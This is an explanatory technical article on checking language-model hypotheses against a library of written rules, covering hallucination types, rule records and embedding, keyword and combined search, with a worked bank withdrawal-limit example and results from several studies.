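# Checking language-model hypotheses against a rule library: embedding search, its errors, and how far it reduces hallucination

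## Hypotheses, rules and hallucinations: the parts of the check

A language model is a program that writes text in response to text. Companies use language models to answer customers, review contracts and look for faults in software, and in all of these tasks the models sometimes make false claims. One way to catch these errors is to search a library of written rules for those closest in meaning to a claim, then test the claim against them. A hypothesis is a claim that has not yet been tested in this way. A rule is a written statement of what must, may or must not hold, with the conditions under which it applies.

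A language model is a probability distribution over text. Developers first fit it to a huge body of writing, a stage called pretraining, and then adjust it to make its answers more useful. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace false statements to both stages. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The later stage does not fix this, because most tests of models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains. An open model, asked for Kalai's birthday with the instruction to answer only if the date was known, produced three different wrong dates in three attempts. A bank's internal rule on withdrawal limits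 is similar to a birthday because no general pattern determines it, and it may never have appeared in the training text.

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines hallucination as fluent text that is inaccurate or lacks outside support. A true statement can therefore count as a hallucination if no source supports it.

A common remedy is grounding, which means giving the model outside text to base its answer on. Lewis and Perez (2020) introduced the best-known form, retrieval-augmented generation, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. A search component fetches passages from a collection, and the model writes its answer with those passages in its input. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes ordinary generation as a function y = f(x) from an input x to an output y. Retrieval adds outside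 knowledge to x before the model computes y.

Expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, such as Stanford's MYCIN for blood infections, already checked cases against rules. They stored hundreds of if-then rules and applied them by logic. Software security still works partly this way. Analysts write patterns of dangerous code as logical rules in query languages such as CodeQL, and a program looks for matches. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* (2026), these rules take a lot of work to maintain, and analysts must adapt them when the style or structure of the code changes. An expert system also needs a description of the case in the exact terms of its rules. Searching by meaning loosens that requirement but introduces errors that exact matching would not make.

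One use for such checks is compliance. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a service that tests a chatbot's answers against a company's policy. *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* recommends it for uses such as mortgage approvals, insurance eligibility and employee benefits. The customer picks the policy in advance, so the service doesn't start with a search. *LogicScan* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is more similar to the check described here. It audits smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often handle money, by retrieving similar logic from a library and having a language model look for safeguards that the contract lacks. Gao and colleagues mined their library from 43,749 long-lived, busy contracts, whereas people write a bank's rules.

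### Why hypotheses are abstract, and what a rule adds

Models that look for faults often start from an overview. In *Hound* (Mueller, 2025), one model is given maps of a software system, but not its code. The maps show who holds which role, where money flows and which permissions guard which function. From these the model proposes suspected faults, such as a permission check that guards most but not all routes to a payment function. A second model then loads the relevant code. In *Code-Augur* (2026), each hypothesis names an assumption that the developers made at a particular place in the code and that an attacker might be able to break.

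The abstraction comes partly from the design of these systems, because a large codebase does not fit into one reading and someone has to decide where to look. It probably also comes from training, since public text has many general accounts of how software fails but few descriptions of any one bank's private system. This is only a tendency, however. *Revelio* (2026), a system that looks for memory faults, gives file names, line ranges and preconditions for its candidates, and still treats them as hypotheses rather than findings.

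An abstract hypothesis leaves open whether the behavior it describes is wrong. A user who raises their own spending limit is using a feature in a budgeting app, but the same act may be a breach in a bank. A model without the local rule has to rely on what is usual, which can mislead it. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes how engineers used Google's Gemini to review code for a technology that isolates virtual machines from the computer hosting them. The design treats almost all code as untrusted, so some memory corruption that would be alarming elsewhere doesn't matter if the host itself causes it. Gemini reported such cases anyway, and the engineers added instructions to reduce the false alarms.

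*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026), a study of models that query company databases, reports that frontier models can generally apply a business rule correctly when they are given it, but cannot reliably infer an unstated one.

Rules also help a reader notice missing checks. In March 2023 the lending service Euler Finance lost about $197 million through a function that let users give tokens away. As Gao and colleagues recount, the function checked that the user had enough tokens, but not that the user would still have enough collateral to cover their debts after the gift. A comparable contract made that collateral check before a withdrawal. The token check looks sensible on its own, so a reader could overlook the missing collateral check without the rule "check the borrower's solvency before any action that reduces collateral".

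### An example library

Suppose a bank's app has withdrawal limits, and a model given a description of the app generates the hypothesis that *an ordinary user could raise their own withdrawal limit*. The bank's library holds five rules.

| Short name | Rule | Bearing on the hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Administrator rule | Only administrators may change limits. | Forbids what the hypothesis describes |
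| Lowering rule | Users may lower their own limit. | Right person, opposite direction |
| Approvals rule | Withdrawals above 10,000 need two approvals. | Concerns withdrawals; silent on who sets limits |
| Logging rule | Limit changes must be logged. | Covers any change, whoever makes it |
| Emergency rule | Support staff may raise a limit for 24 hours in an emergency. | Right direction, different person |

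All five rules share vocabulary with the hypothesis, but only one determines whether it is correct. The library also doesn't mark exceptions, which is a common flaw. Taken literally, the administrator rule contradicts both the lowering rule and the emergency rule, since neither users nor support staff are administrators. A human reader would treat the two narrower rules as exceptions.

### The five steps

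1. Propose. The model writes the hypothesis, in general terms and without reference to any rule.

2. Search. A retriever scores the rules by closeness of meaning to the hypothesis, using lists of numbers (embeddings) that represent the texts, and returns the best few. Say it returns the administrator rule and the lowering rule.

3. Attach. The general terms of a rule give way to the particulars of the case. "Limits" becomes the withdrawal limit on account 4471. The account belongs to Dana, a customer with no staff role. The result is a constraint, which is something definite enough to test: Dana must not be able to raise the withdrawal limit on account 4471.

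4. Test. Someone, or some program, compares the hypothesis with the constraint and with what is known about the case. This may take nothing but reading. It may also take a trial, in which a tester logs in as Dana, asks for a higher limit and looks at whether the limit has changed.

5. Give a verdict, together with the rule and the evidence it rests on.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* works through an example of a stricter form of attaching and testing. A policy grants parental leave to full-time employees with more than 12 months of service. An employee tells a chatbot that they work full time and have been there for 18 months, and the chatbot answers that they are eligible. Language models first translate the exchange into variables: full-time is true, months of service is 18, and the claim is that eligibility is true. A solver, a program that tests logical consistency, then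 compares these values with the rule and confirms the claim. AWS separates the stages because they fail differently. The translation may be wrong, but if it is right, the solver's result is sound.

### Three verdicts

The verdict is supported, contradicted or undecided, a division long used in fact-checking research. *FEVER* (2018), a dataset of 185,445 claims that people checked by hand against Wikipedia, has the labels Supported, Refuted and NotEnoughInfo. The best system in the paper reached the right label 51% of the time, but only 32% when it also had to retrieve the right evidence for claims labelled Supported or Refuted. Those scores are old, but recent models can still reach the right verdict without sound evidence. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) audited explanations of software faults by four recent models and found that about 60% of the correct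 verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. This is why the fifth step requires the rule and the evidence as well as the verdict.

In the bank's case, the verdict depends on what "could" means. If the hypothesis means that the bank permits an ordinary user to raise the limit, the administrator rule contradicts it, and the lowering rule does not change that. If it means that the software lets an ordinary user raise the limit, whatever the bank permits, no rule can settle it, and the verdict stays undecided until someone reads the code or tries it. If Dana's request goes through, the trial supports the hypothesis, and the result should be treated as a security fault because it breaks the administrator rule. A checker that confuses the two meanings will dismiss real faults because the rules forbid them.

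A hypothesis is also undecided when the rules are clear but the facts are incomplete. For example, "A member of staff could raise Dana's limit" is true of a support worker in an emergency and false of a cashier when there is no emergency. AWS's service labels this outcome SATISFIABLE and returns one scenario in which the claim holds and one in which it fails, so a reader can see which condition is missing.

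If the search finds no rule that bears on the hypothesis, the act may still be forbidden. Some logic-programming systems treat whatever they fail to prove as false. This works for a train timetable, where a 9:15 that isn't listed doesn't run, but it requires a complete list and an exhaustive search. A rule library is seldom complete, because people write rules for the cases they have thought of, and a search that returns only the best few matches is not exhaustive. If the retriever had returned only the approvals rule and the logging rule, nothing in the results would have forbidden Dana's request, even though the administrator rule would still have been in force.

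A bank can adopt the opposite default, as many access-control systems do, and forbid whatever no rule allows. That default is itself a rule and belongs in the library, but the search can still miss other rules. A checker that missed the emergency rule would wrongly report that support staff may never raise a limit. The checker therefore has to treat "no rule found" as undecided under either default.

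### Four kinds of hallucination

A rule library supplies norms, but it contains no observations of the case and does not guarantee that anyone reasons correctly from those norms. How much it helps against a hallucination depends heavily on the kind of hallucination.

The model may invent a rule, such as "customers with verified identity may raise their own limit", that the bank does not have. The same error occurs in law, where Damien Charlotin, a researcher who keeps a database of court cases with hallucinated material, had found 2,334 such cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The quarterly count fell from 462 at the start of the year to 376 in the third quarter, which Charlotin attributes largely to better models and tools. The problem is larger in science. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million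 references and conservatively estimated 146,932 invented ones in 2025 alone. A rule library is a strong check against this error, because a lookup can establish whether the library contains the cited rule. The lookup should use the rule's number or exact wording, since a similarity search that always returns its best few matches will return something even for a rule that does not exist.

A real rule wrongly cited is harder to catch. For example, the model might argue that Dana may raise the limit because limit changes must be logged and the app logs them. The logging rule exists, but it doesn't give anyone permission to raise the limit. In the audit by Hu and colleagues, the model Sonnet-5 called a function vulnerable and cited CVE-2019-6974, a real entry in the public catalogue of software flaws that describes a different type of defect. Sonnet-5 cited outside knowledge of this sort in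 44% of its answers, and 61% of those claims were wrong, while the other three models hardly cited any. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives a subtler example, in which a model rightly refuses a mortgage but gives the threshold in the guidelines as 0.7 when it is 0.6. The library helps by putting the true text next to the claim, but somebody still has to compare them. For court cases that do not support the point at issue, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recommends simply reading them carefully.

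The library can do almost nothing to catch invented facts about the case. Suppose the model states that the app's settings page has an editable limit field when it has none. Even if all five rules are correct and correctly applied, the verdict will be false, with a genuine citation attached. AWS warns that its service might pass the sentence "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" as valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. Hu and colleagues found that between 19% and 34% of each model's answers relied on claims about code or conventions that the model had not been shown. Only checking the code or logs, or running a trial, can correct a false observation, although a rule can indicate which observation to make.

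The last kind is an invalid inference from true premises. For example, a model might conclude that users may raise their own limit because they may lower it, and lowering and raising are both changes. Alansari and Luqman class such errors as logical inconsistency, and Hu and colleagues describe explanations that trace a fault step by step and then declare the code safe. The library supplies the premises but does not control the steps between them. A solver can check those steps, but only after somebody has translated the rule into logic, and translating "lower" as "change" would build the same mistake into the rule.

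## How a rule library is written and indexed

"Only administrators may change limits" may be clear enough to someone who works at the bank, but a checker also needs a record of which limits the rule covers and that the lowering rule and the emergency rule are exceptions to it. Library entries therefore often divide a rule into parts. The scope is the system and objects the rule covers. The conditions determine when it applies, and the norm is the state or action it requires, permits or forbids. The exceptions are cases in which the rule is overridden. The source, version and dates of validity let a reader trace the rule to a document and let a search skip text no longer in force.

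Written out in full, the administrator rule might read:

> In the retail app, nobody except an administrator may change a customer's withdrawal limit. Customers may, however, lower their own limit, and support staff may raise a limit for up to 24 hours in an emergency. (Account Controls Policy, section 4.2, version 3, in force from 1 March 2026.)

The same rule as a symbolic record:

| Part | Entry |
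| --- | --- |
| Scope | `system = retail_app`; `object = withdrawal_limit` |
| Conditions | `action = change` and `role(actor) ≠ administrator` |
| Norm | `forbidden` |
| Exception: lowering rule | `actor = account_owner` and `new_limit < old_limit` |
| Exception: emergency rule | `role(actor) = support` and `new_limit > old_limit` and `emergency` and `duration ≤ 24h` |
| Source | Account Controls Policy, section 4.2 |
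| Version | 3 |
| Valid | from 2026-03-01, no end date |

A program can check this record line by line. If Dana asks for a higher limit, the conditions hold and neither exception applies, so the rule forbids the request. Writing the record also reveals that "emergency" is still undefined and that neither version stops administrators from raising the limits on their own accounts.

OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021) defines a standard format for records of this kind, designed for laws, contracts and court decisions. The format can represent whom a rule binds, its jurisdiction, when it is valid and who wrote the record. It also handles defeasible rules, which other rules can override. A rule can have several interpretations, each with its own origin, which would help if the bank's lawyers and its support team understood "emergency" differently.

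Kong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search*, add a slot for evidence, meaning the records that would show whether someone broke the rule. They found that language models often write workplace rules that read well but depend on records nobody keeps. For instance, a rule about restaurant attendance might rely on staff testimony when the restaurant stores only check-in times. Their system fills in the slots before writing the prose, which raised the average quality score, as graded by another model, from 68.8% to 81.0%. In the bank's library, the evidence for the administrator rule is the log that the logging rule requires. Without that log, the administrator rule would still apply, but nobody could check past changes against it.

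### Choosing what to search on

A search by meaning compares embeddings, and whoever builds the library chooses which text to embed as the search key. *M-RAG* (2026) points out that this key can differ from the text the search returns. The search can match a short description and return the whole rule, with its exceptions, to the checker. An omission in the description can still misdirect the search, but the checker reads the full text of any rule that the search returns.

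This separation helps most when rules and queries use different language. In *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems*, Alexander, Leonen and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe each theorem in plain English and embedded the description instead of the formal statement. They tested the search on 111 queries that mathematicians had written from memory. With the same small embedding model, the right theorem appeared in the top 20 results for 25.2% of queries, up from 9.0% with formal statements. In a smaller collection, letting the model also read the first section of the theorem's paper raised the share of correct theorems in the top ten from 65.8% to 73.7%, whereas adding only the abstract did not help. A model that describes a bank's rules should probably see the surrounding policy too, since the definitions may be several pages away.

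The key can also be the whole text, the title or a list of keywords. *RAG without Forgetting* (2026) notes that the whole text keeps all the information but can add noise, and that titles work especially well on question-and-answer forums, where people phrase them as questions. Example cases can also serve as keys, as can the code that a rule governs. PropertyGPT, a smart-contract system, searches by that code.

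Another option is to write likely questions in advance. In *Bridging the Question-Answer Gap in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a model generates several questions for each passage that the passage could answer, and the search compares the user's question with the generated ones. The administrator rule doesn't mention ordinary users or raising a limit, so the key "Can a customer raise their own withdrawal limit?" would be much closer to the hypothesis than the rule itself.

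Guessed questions can also make a search worse. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Search Index*, tested them on collections of database tables. They improved the average score of a keyword search by 37% but lowered the scores of two embedding models by 3% and 7%. Lee and colleagues' own system gives each document several keys and scores it by the best match:

score(query, document) = the highest value of relevance(query, key) over all the document's keys

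Under this formula an extra key can raise a document's score but never lower it, so a careless key makes a rule appear for unrelated hypotheses. The system therefore tests whether the document supports each new key, whether the key describes something specific to that document, and whether it is far enough from the keys of competing documents. "Customers and their withdrawal limits" is an accurate key for the lowering rule, but it would fail the second test because it fits most of the bank's library equally well. On the same tables, these revised keys improved the two embedding models' scores by 18% and 16%.

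### Splitting and merging rules

Small entries can also separate a rule from its exception. *Chunking German Legal Code* (Prior, Milanova and Schultz, 2026) compared 21 ways of dividing and indexing the German Civil Code. In one of them, a language model chose the boundaries and put one between two sentences of Section 112. The first sentence gives a minor who has permission to run a business full capacity to make the contracts that the business involves. The second excludes contracts that need a family court's approval. A search could therefore return the rule without its exception.

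Prior and colleagues ran 525 questions from laypeople against each version and measured recall, the share of the relevant sections that appeared in the top ten. Subsections scored 0.47 and whole sections 0.46, while fixed-length blocks and the boundaries chosen by the model did worst. Single sentences were not significantly worse than whole sections. The experiment traced every match back to its full section before scoring it, so the result supports using small pieces of text as search keys but gives little evidence about returning only those pieces to a checker.

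Merging causes a different problem. Prior and colleagues suggest that when several provisions share one embedding, it ends up closer to their common topic and further from any single provision. If the bank put all five rules into one entry called "Limits", a search for almost anything about limits would return it. But a question about who approves a payment of 12,000 might match another entry better, because the approvals rule would be only a fifth of the text.

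Some sentences make no sense on their own. *CRAwLeR* (2026), a dataset for legal search, splits a Polish law on the fire service at line breaks. One entry contains only the statement that "paragraph 1" does not affect the powers of a certain official, which cannot be understood without paragraph 1. For a similar reason, *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a test of how well models read laws that change over time, keeps sub-clauses inside their parent clause. The bank's library has separate entries for the lowering and emergency rules, so its record of the administrator rule needs links to both. A search that finds the administrator rule can then follow the links and return the exceptions, even if their own scores are low.

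### Where the rules come from

Experts write many rule libraries by hand. Sigma, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks on computer systems, has more than 3,000 rules. Experts can include practical knowledge that no policy contains. For example, one rule in the documentation of Wazuh, a security-monitoring product, detects database errors in Python applications, which can be a sign of an attack. The rule's record lists ordinary bugs as a cause of false alarms, along with the rule's author and the payment-card and data-protection provisions it supports.

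Other libraries come from existing policy documents. OASIS describes the traditional method, in which a specialist reads a legal text, picks out the norms and encodes them in a formal language. A language model can do the first pass, but small choices in its instructions affect the resulting library. The guideline in *Time Present and Time Past* numbers clauses consecutively through the whole document, even if the printed numbering restarts in each chapter. The first clause of chapter 6 might then become clause 44. A library built this way should also store the printed number, or a lookup could reject a correct citation as invented.

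A third source is data on past cases, in which a program can look for regularities and store them as rules. These regularities show what people commonly did, which may differ from what was permitted. If cashiers at the bank had often changed limits without anyone objecting, a program might learn that cashiers may change limits, although the administrator rule forbids it. Learned rules are therefore safer as advice on how to do a task than as statements of what a bank permits, unless someone with authority approves them.

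*Large Language Models can Learn Rules* (Zhu, Xue and colleagues, 2023) introduced Hypotheses-to-Theories, an early method for building a rule library. A language model answers practice questions and states each rule it uses. A program counts how often each rule appears and how many of the answers that use it are right. A rule that appears in 20 answers, 15 of them correct, has a confidence of 0.75. Rules that meet a minimum for both number of appearances and confidence go into the library. With the library in its input, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 50.6% to 64.3% on questions about family relationships, and from 57.4% to 78.4% on sums in unfamiliar number systems such as base 9. The counts are only rough evidence, since a wrong answer counts against every rule used in it, including sound ones. GPT-4 also had trouble finding rules in a long unsorted list, so Zhu and colleagues grouped them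 under headings. Their experiments used at most about 500 rules.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *RuAG*, search the data directly. A language model first removes attributes that look irrelevant. The search then starts from a rule with no conditions and adds one condition at a time. It scores each version by how often the predicted outcome occurs in the cases that meet the conditions. There are far too many combinations to try them all, so a method called Monte Carlo tree search chooses which branch to extend. It picks the branch with the highest value of

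X̄ + C√(2 ln N / n)

where X̄ is the branch's average score so far, n is the number of times the search has visited it, N is the number of visits to its parent and C is a constant. The second term is large for branches that the search has rarely tried, which keeps it from settling too early on the first good rule.

In a computer system's logs, RuAG found a rule that events E11 and E28 together indicate a fault, which was true in 96% of cases. The program translates such rules into English and adds them to the model's input. On a test of fault detection in these logs, GPT-4's F1 score, which penalizes both missed faults and false alarms, was 92.6% with RuAG's rules, 60.1% with no rules and 58.7% with the older method, Hypotheses-to-Theories. In a task about relations between people and places, 500 rounds of searching produced 21 rules, all correct, while 1,000 rounds produced only 23, one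 of them wrong.

Gao, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RIMRULE*, learn from failures. Their system studies a language model that uses software tools, such as a database of family trees. When the model fails at a task, the system has it compare the failed attempt with a correct one and propose an if-then rule. The rule survives this stage only if it improves the result on the same task. The system then shortens the library by the principle of minimum description length, which favors the library with the lowest total cost:

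total cost = α × (length of all the rules) − [k log p + (n − k) log(1 − p)]

Here n is the number of failures, k is the number that the library fixes, p is k/n, and α sets how heavily length counts. With 100 failures and logarithms to base 2, the second term is 72 bits for a library that fixes 80 failures and 88 bits for one that fixes 70. Deleting a rule that accounts for those ten fixes is therefore worthwhile only if it saves more than 16 bits of length. But the term is symmetrical, so it is also 72 bits for a library that fixes only 20 failures. When a library fixes fewer than half the failures, deleting a useful rule lowers the term and so looks like an improvement. Gao, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that fixing nothing would minimize this term, and they rely on starting from a library that already fixes many failures.

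The shorter library worked better in tests. On BFCL, a set of tool-use tasks, Llama 3.2's accuracy was 50.1% without rules, 54.8% with all 151 proposed rules, and 56.6% after consolidation cut them to 121.

RIMRULE stores each rule both in prose and as a symbolic record with five fields: topic, situation, action, strength and type of tool. Gao, Yao and colleagues compared searching on the two forms:

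| What the search compares | Accuracy on ToolHop | Accuracy on BFCL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prose | 29.4% | 54.1% |
| Symbolic records | 31.1% | 56.6% |

The standard deviations are between 1.0 and 1.3 points, so the advantage on ToolHop, another set of tool-use tasks, is slight. The figures measure whether the model completed the task, not whether the search found the right rule. Both versions give the model the rule in prose, but the symbolic version first removes rules for unavailable tools, so some of the gain may come from that filter.

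The records lose detail. Two of the sample rules, both about checking a product's stock, have identical records. Another, about confirming that a tool exists before calling it, is filed under "transportation". In a bank, the administrator rule and the lowering rule would be indistinguishable if their records had only "limits" and "change" in their fields.

### Duplicates and overlaps

Libraries accumulate duplicates as people add rules without checking the old ones. When a search returns a fixed number of results, duplicates take places that other rules could fill. If it returns five rules and four are copies of the logging rule, only one place is left for any other rule, such as the administrator rule.

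In *RuleGenie*, Shukla, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) studied redundant rules in security monitoring, where such rules also produce redundant alarms. They counted 139 redundant rules among 2,347 from Sigma and 58 among 1,640 from the software company Splunk. Their system embeds every rule and finds the five nearest to each rule under review. A language model then compares each pair and recommends keeping the better rule, merging the two or keeping both, and a human analyst decides. The embedding step cut the time per rule from 32 minutes to 24 seconds. Checking the five nearest rules caught 97% of the redundant Sigma rules, while checking only the nearest would have caught 38%.

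When Shukla and colleagues added new Sigma rules to the existing set, a model small enough to run on one graphics card found 91% of the redundant ones, and analysts judged 94% of its recommendations correct. Its recommendations for new Splunk rules were correct 80% of the time. Shukla and colleagues warn against relying on embeddings alone because two rules can have similar wording but cover different threats.

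Some rules overlap because one is broader. Splunk has a rule that raises an alarm when a user shuts down unusually many machines on Amazon's cloud, and another that does the same for any cloud provider. The narrower rule may be unnecessary, because the broader one would raise the alarm anyway. In a bank's policy, however, deleting the narrower rule could be a serious mistake. The administrator rule covers every change of limit, including those the emergency rule permits, but without the emergency rule the support staff would lose their permission to act. Before removing a narrower rule, a reviewer has to check that both rules lead to the same outcome.

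## How embedding search matches a hypothesis to rules

An encoder is a neural network that turns a text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Developers usually train it on pairs of related texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it, along with unrelated texts. Training adjusts the network until related texts get similar embeddings and unrelated texts get different ones. A computer can then search by meaning very quickly by comparing embeddings.

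### The search step by step

The encoder first converts each rule's search key into an embedding, and a program stores the results. The bank does this once for the whole library, then re-encodes only the rules it edits. If it switches to another encoder, it has to re-encode the whole library, because embeddings from different encoders are not comparable.

When a hypothesis arrives, the same encoder converts it too. The query can include some context as well. In the simplest search that Gao, Yao and colleagues tried for RIMRULE, the encoder reads the user's request together with the list of available tools. A program then computes the cosine similarity between the hypothesis h and each rule r:

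cos(h, r) = (h₁r₁ + h₂r₂ + … + hₙrₙ) / (|h| × |r|)

Here |h| is the length of the hypothesis embedding, √(h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ²), and |r| is the length of the rule embedding, calculated the same way. The score is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The program sorts the rules by this score and returns the top k.

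Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. For the bank's library, suppose each embedding has only three numbers, which stand roughly for changes to limits, account holders and staff authority. The hypothesis that an ordinary user could raise their own withdrawal limit has the embedding (2, 2, 1), with length 3. The lowering rule has (3, 4, 0), with length 5. Their similarity is (2×3 + 2×4 + 1×0) / (3×5) = 14/15, or about 0.93. The table shows invented embeddings for all five rules and a keyword score, which the next part explains.

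| Rule | Embedding | Cosine similarity | Keyword score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowering rule | (3, 4, 0) | 0.93 | 3.06 |
| Administrator rule | (4, 0, 3) | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Emergency rule | (6, 0, 8) | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Logging rule | (2, −1, 2) | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Approvals rule | (0, 0, 1) | 0.33 | 1.39 |

With k = 2, the search returns the lowering rule and the administrator rule. With k = 1, it returns only the lowering rule, which can't settle the hypothesis. The lowering rule scores highest because, like the hypothesis, it is about account holders changing their own limits, though it concerns the opposite change.

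Without the division by length, the emergency rule would come first, scoring 20 to the lowering rule's 14, only because the numbers in its embedding are larger. Many systems scale every embedding to length 1 in advance, so they only need to compute the top line of the formula.

The builder can also set a minimum score, so that a hypothesis about parking permits returns nothing.

### Keyword scores and combined searches

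The older way to search is to count shared words. The standard formula, BM25, adds up a score for every word of the query that appears in the rule:

score = sum of idf(word) × f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + bL))

Here f is the number of times the word appears in the rule, and L is the rule's length divided by the average rule length. The constant k₁ limits how much repetition counts, and b sets how strongly the formula penalizes long rules. Rare words get more weight through idf, which equals ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)), where N is the number of rules and n is the number that contain the word.

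"Limit" appears in four of the bank's five rules, so its weight is only 0.29. "Raise" appears in one and has a weight of 1.39. If b is 0 and each word appears once, the fraction equals 1 and the score is the sum of the weights. The lowering rule shares "user", "own" and "limit" with the hypothesis and scores 3.06. This treats singular and plural as the same word and skips small words such as "an" and "their". The administrator rule shares only "limit", because the hypothesis doesn't mention administrators, so it ties for last place even though it is the one rule that decides whether the bank permits the act.

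Keyword search does well when queries and rules use the same terms. *Can Semantic Geometry Teach an AI Judgement?* (2026) reports that a simple word-overlap method beat a meaning-based system on an artificial set of policies and actions. The word-overlap method found the governing policy in all 2,880 instances and returned a median of 1.5 policies per action, from sets of up to 128. However, the artificial policies contained fixed terms that the method could match, so the result may not extend to policies that use implication or unfamiliar paraphrase. Even though the search found the governing policy every time, the system still escalated every action instead of deciding it.

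Many search systems combine embedding and keyword search. The raw scores are on different scales, so a common approach, reciprocal rank fusion, uses only each rule's position in the two lists. It gives a rule 1/(60 + position) for each list and adds the two values. In the bank's library, the lowering rule stays first. The emergency rule is third by embedding and second by keywords, for a total of 0.0320. The administrator rule is second by embedding and joint fourth by keywords, for 0.0318. A combined search with k = 2 would therefore miss the administrator rule, which embedding search alone had found. Combining helps when one method finds a rule that the other misses, but a poor ranking from one method can also push out a good result from the other.

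### Why rules are harder to find than facts

A question about a fact usually shares words, or at least a subject, with the passage that answers it. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improve Rule Retrieval and Reasoning with Self-Induction and Relevance ReEstimate* why a question and the rule it needs often lack this overlap. The question describes particular people and things, while the rule describes types of people and things. In one of their examples, a question mentions environmental law in California. The matching rule says that if Legislation Y applies to Region Z, then Person X in that region must obey Legislation Y. The rule says "Region Z" instead of "California", and the question never states that the law "applies to" California. The rule also contains a conclusion that the question leaves the reader to work out. And because the search runs before the particulars of the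 case are attached to the rule's general terms, it can't tell whether they fit.

In *Beyond Factual Knowledge*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) isolate this problem with a test built from 4.94 million deliberately arbitrary rules, such as one under which entering a forest sets you on fire, so a model can't answer from general knowledge. They also trained a language model to select rules itself. The rules' embeddings go directly into the model, and training adjusts its attention, the mechanism that weighs different parts of the input, until the model picks out the right rules. It selects rules again before each reasoning step, because one rule's conclusion may determine which rule is needed next. In a library of 10,000 rules, it ranked the right rule first over 85% of the time, more than 60 percentage points above the best alternative. A model can therefore learn to match cases to abstract rules,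 but this one was trained on a huge number of questions already labeled with the right rules, and a bank is unlikely to have that much labeled data.

### Searching with a guessed rule

Huang and colleagues tried a method called Self-Induction Augmented Retrieval (SIAR), which needs no training. A language model reads the question and a few examples, then writes a general rule that might help answer the question. The search uses this guessed rule as its query, so it compares one rule with another instead of a story with a rule.

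A second stage, Rule Relevance ReEstimate (R3), reranks the results. The language model receives the original question and the top 20 rules and writes out a new order. Its instructions are to favor rules whose general terms fit the facts of the question and rules that would help with the reasoning. An encoder embeds each rule before it receives the question, whereas a reranker processes the two together and can detect that a rule covers the wrong person. Reranking every rule in a large library would be slow and expensive, so the reranker receives only the search results and can't recover a rule ranked below the top 20.

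The tests used three datasets from a collection that Sun, Zhang and colleagues assembled for *Beyond Instruction Following* (2024), with one right rule for each question:

- CLUTRR has short stories about families and asks how two people are related. Its 1,048 rules are chains of kinship, such as "if A has a sister B, B has a sister C…".
- ULogic has 830 rules about everyday matters, for instance when a place has access to a drink. A language model wrote the questions by filling in the rules' general terms.
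- CAIL2018 has Chinese criminal cases and asks for the charge. Its 166 rules come from the criminal code.

The next table shows how often the search ranked the right rule first (recall at rank 1) with Qwen2.5-72B as the model. The dense searches used a small encoder and, in rows after the first, took only the guess as the query. The later keyword searches used both the guess and the question.

| Search | CLUTRR | ULogic | CAIL2018 |
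| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense (embedding), question only | 2.1% | 30.4% | 9.0% |
| Dense, guessed rule | 11.7% | 64.8% | 76.5% |
| Dense, guessed rule, then reordering | 14.0% | 88.2% | 81.3% |
| Keyword (BM25), question only | 6.7% | 68.9% | 25.3% |
| Keyword, guessed rule and question | 11.1% | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Keyword, guessed rule and question, then reordering | 14.3% | 92.2% | 86.1% |

GPT-4o did about as well as Qwen2.5-72B on most of these tests, though a dense search using its guesses found the right law in only 56.0% of the legal cases.

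The improvements are large, but some of the starting figures are probably lower than they need to be. Huang and colleagues name an English encoder, while the examples Sun and colleagues give from CAIL2018 are in Chinese. In one of them, the description of a bid-rigging case repeats the statute almost word for word, which should make the rule easy to find. The 9.0% may therefore be due more to the wrong encoder than to abstract rules.

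The size of the encoder also matters. The small one has 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. With a 9-billion-parameter encoder, a plain search on ULogic ranked the right rule first in 74.9% of cases, compared with 30.4% for the small encoder, and in the top ten in 97.8%. Combining the question with a guess from a smaller language model, Qwen2.5-7B, raised the first-place figure to 86.4%, and reordering raised it to 90.8%. The gain from guessing was much smaller than with the small encoder.

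CLUTRR remained difficult throughout. Even with guessing and reordering, dense search put the right rule in the top ten only 30.3% of the time. Nearly all of CLUTRR's rules use the same few family words and differ in the order of the links. A bank's library has a milder version of this problem, since "users may lower their limit" and "users may not raise their limit" also share most of their words.

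Reordering the search results can account for much of the gain. On ULogic, when Qwen2.5-7B reordered the results of a plain dense search without guessing anything, recall at rank 1 rose from 30.4% to 70.1%. But reordering needs a capable model. On CLUTRR, the same 7B model's guesses raised recall from 2.1% to 5.5%, but its reordering then lowered recall to 2.4%.

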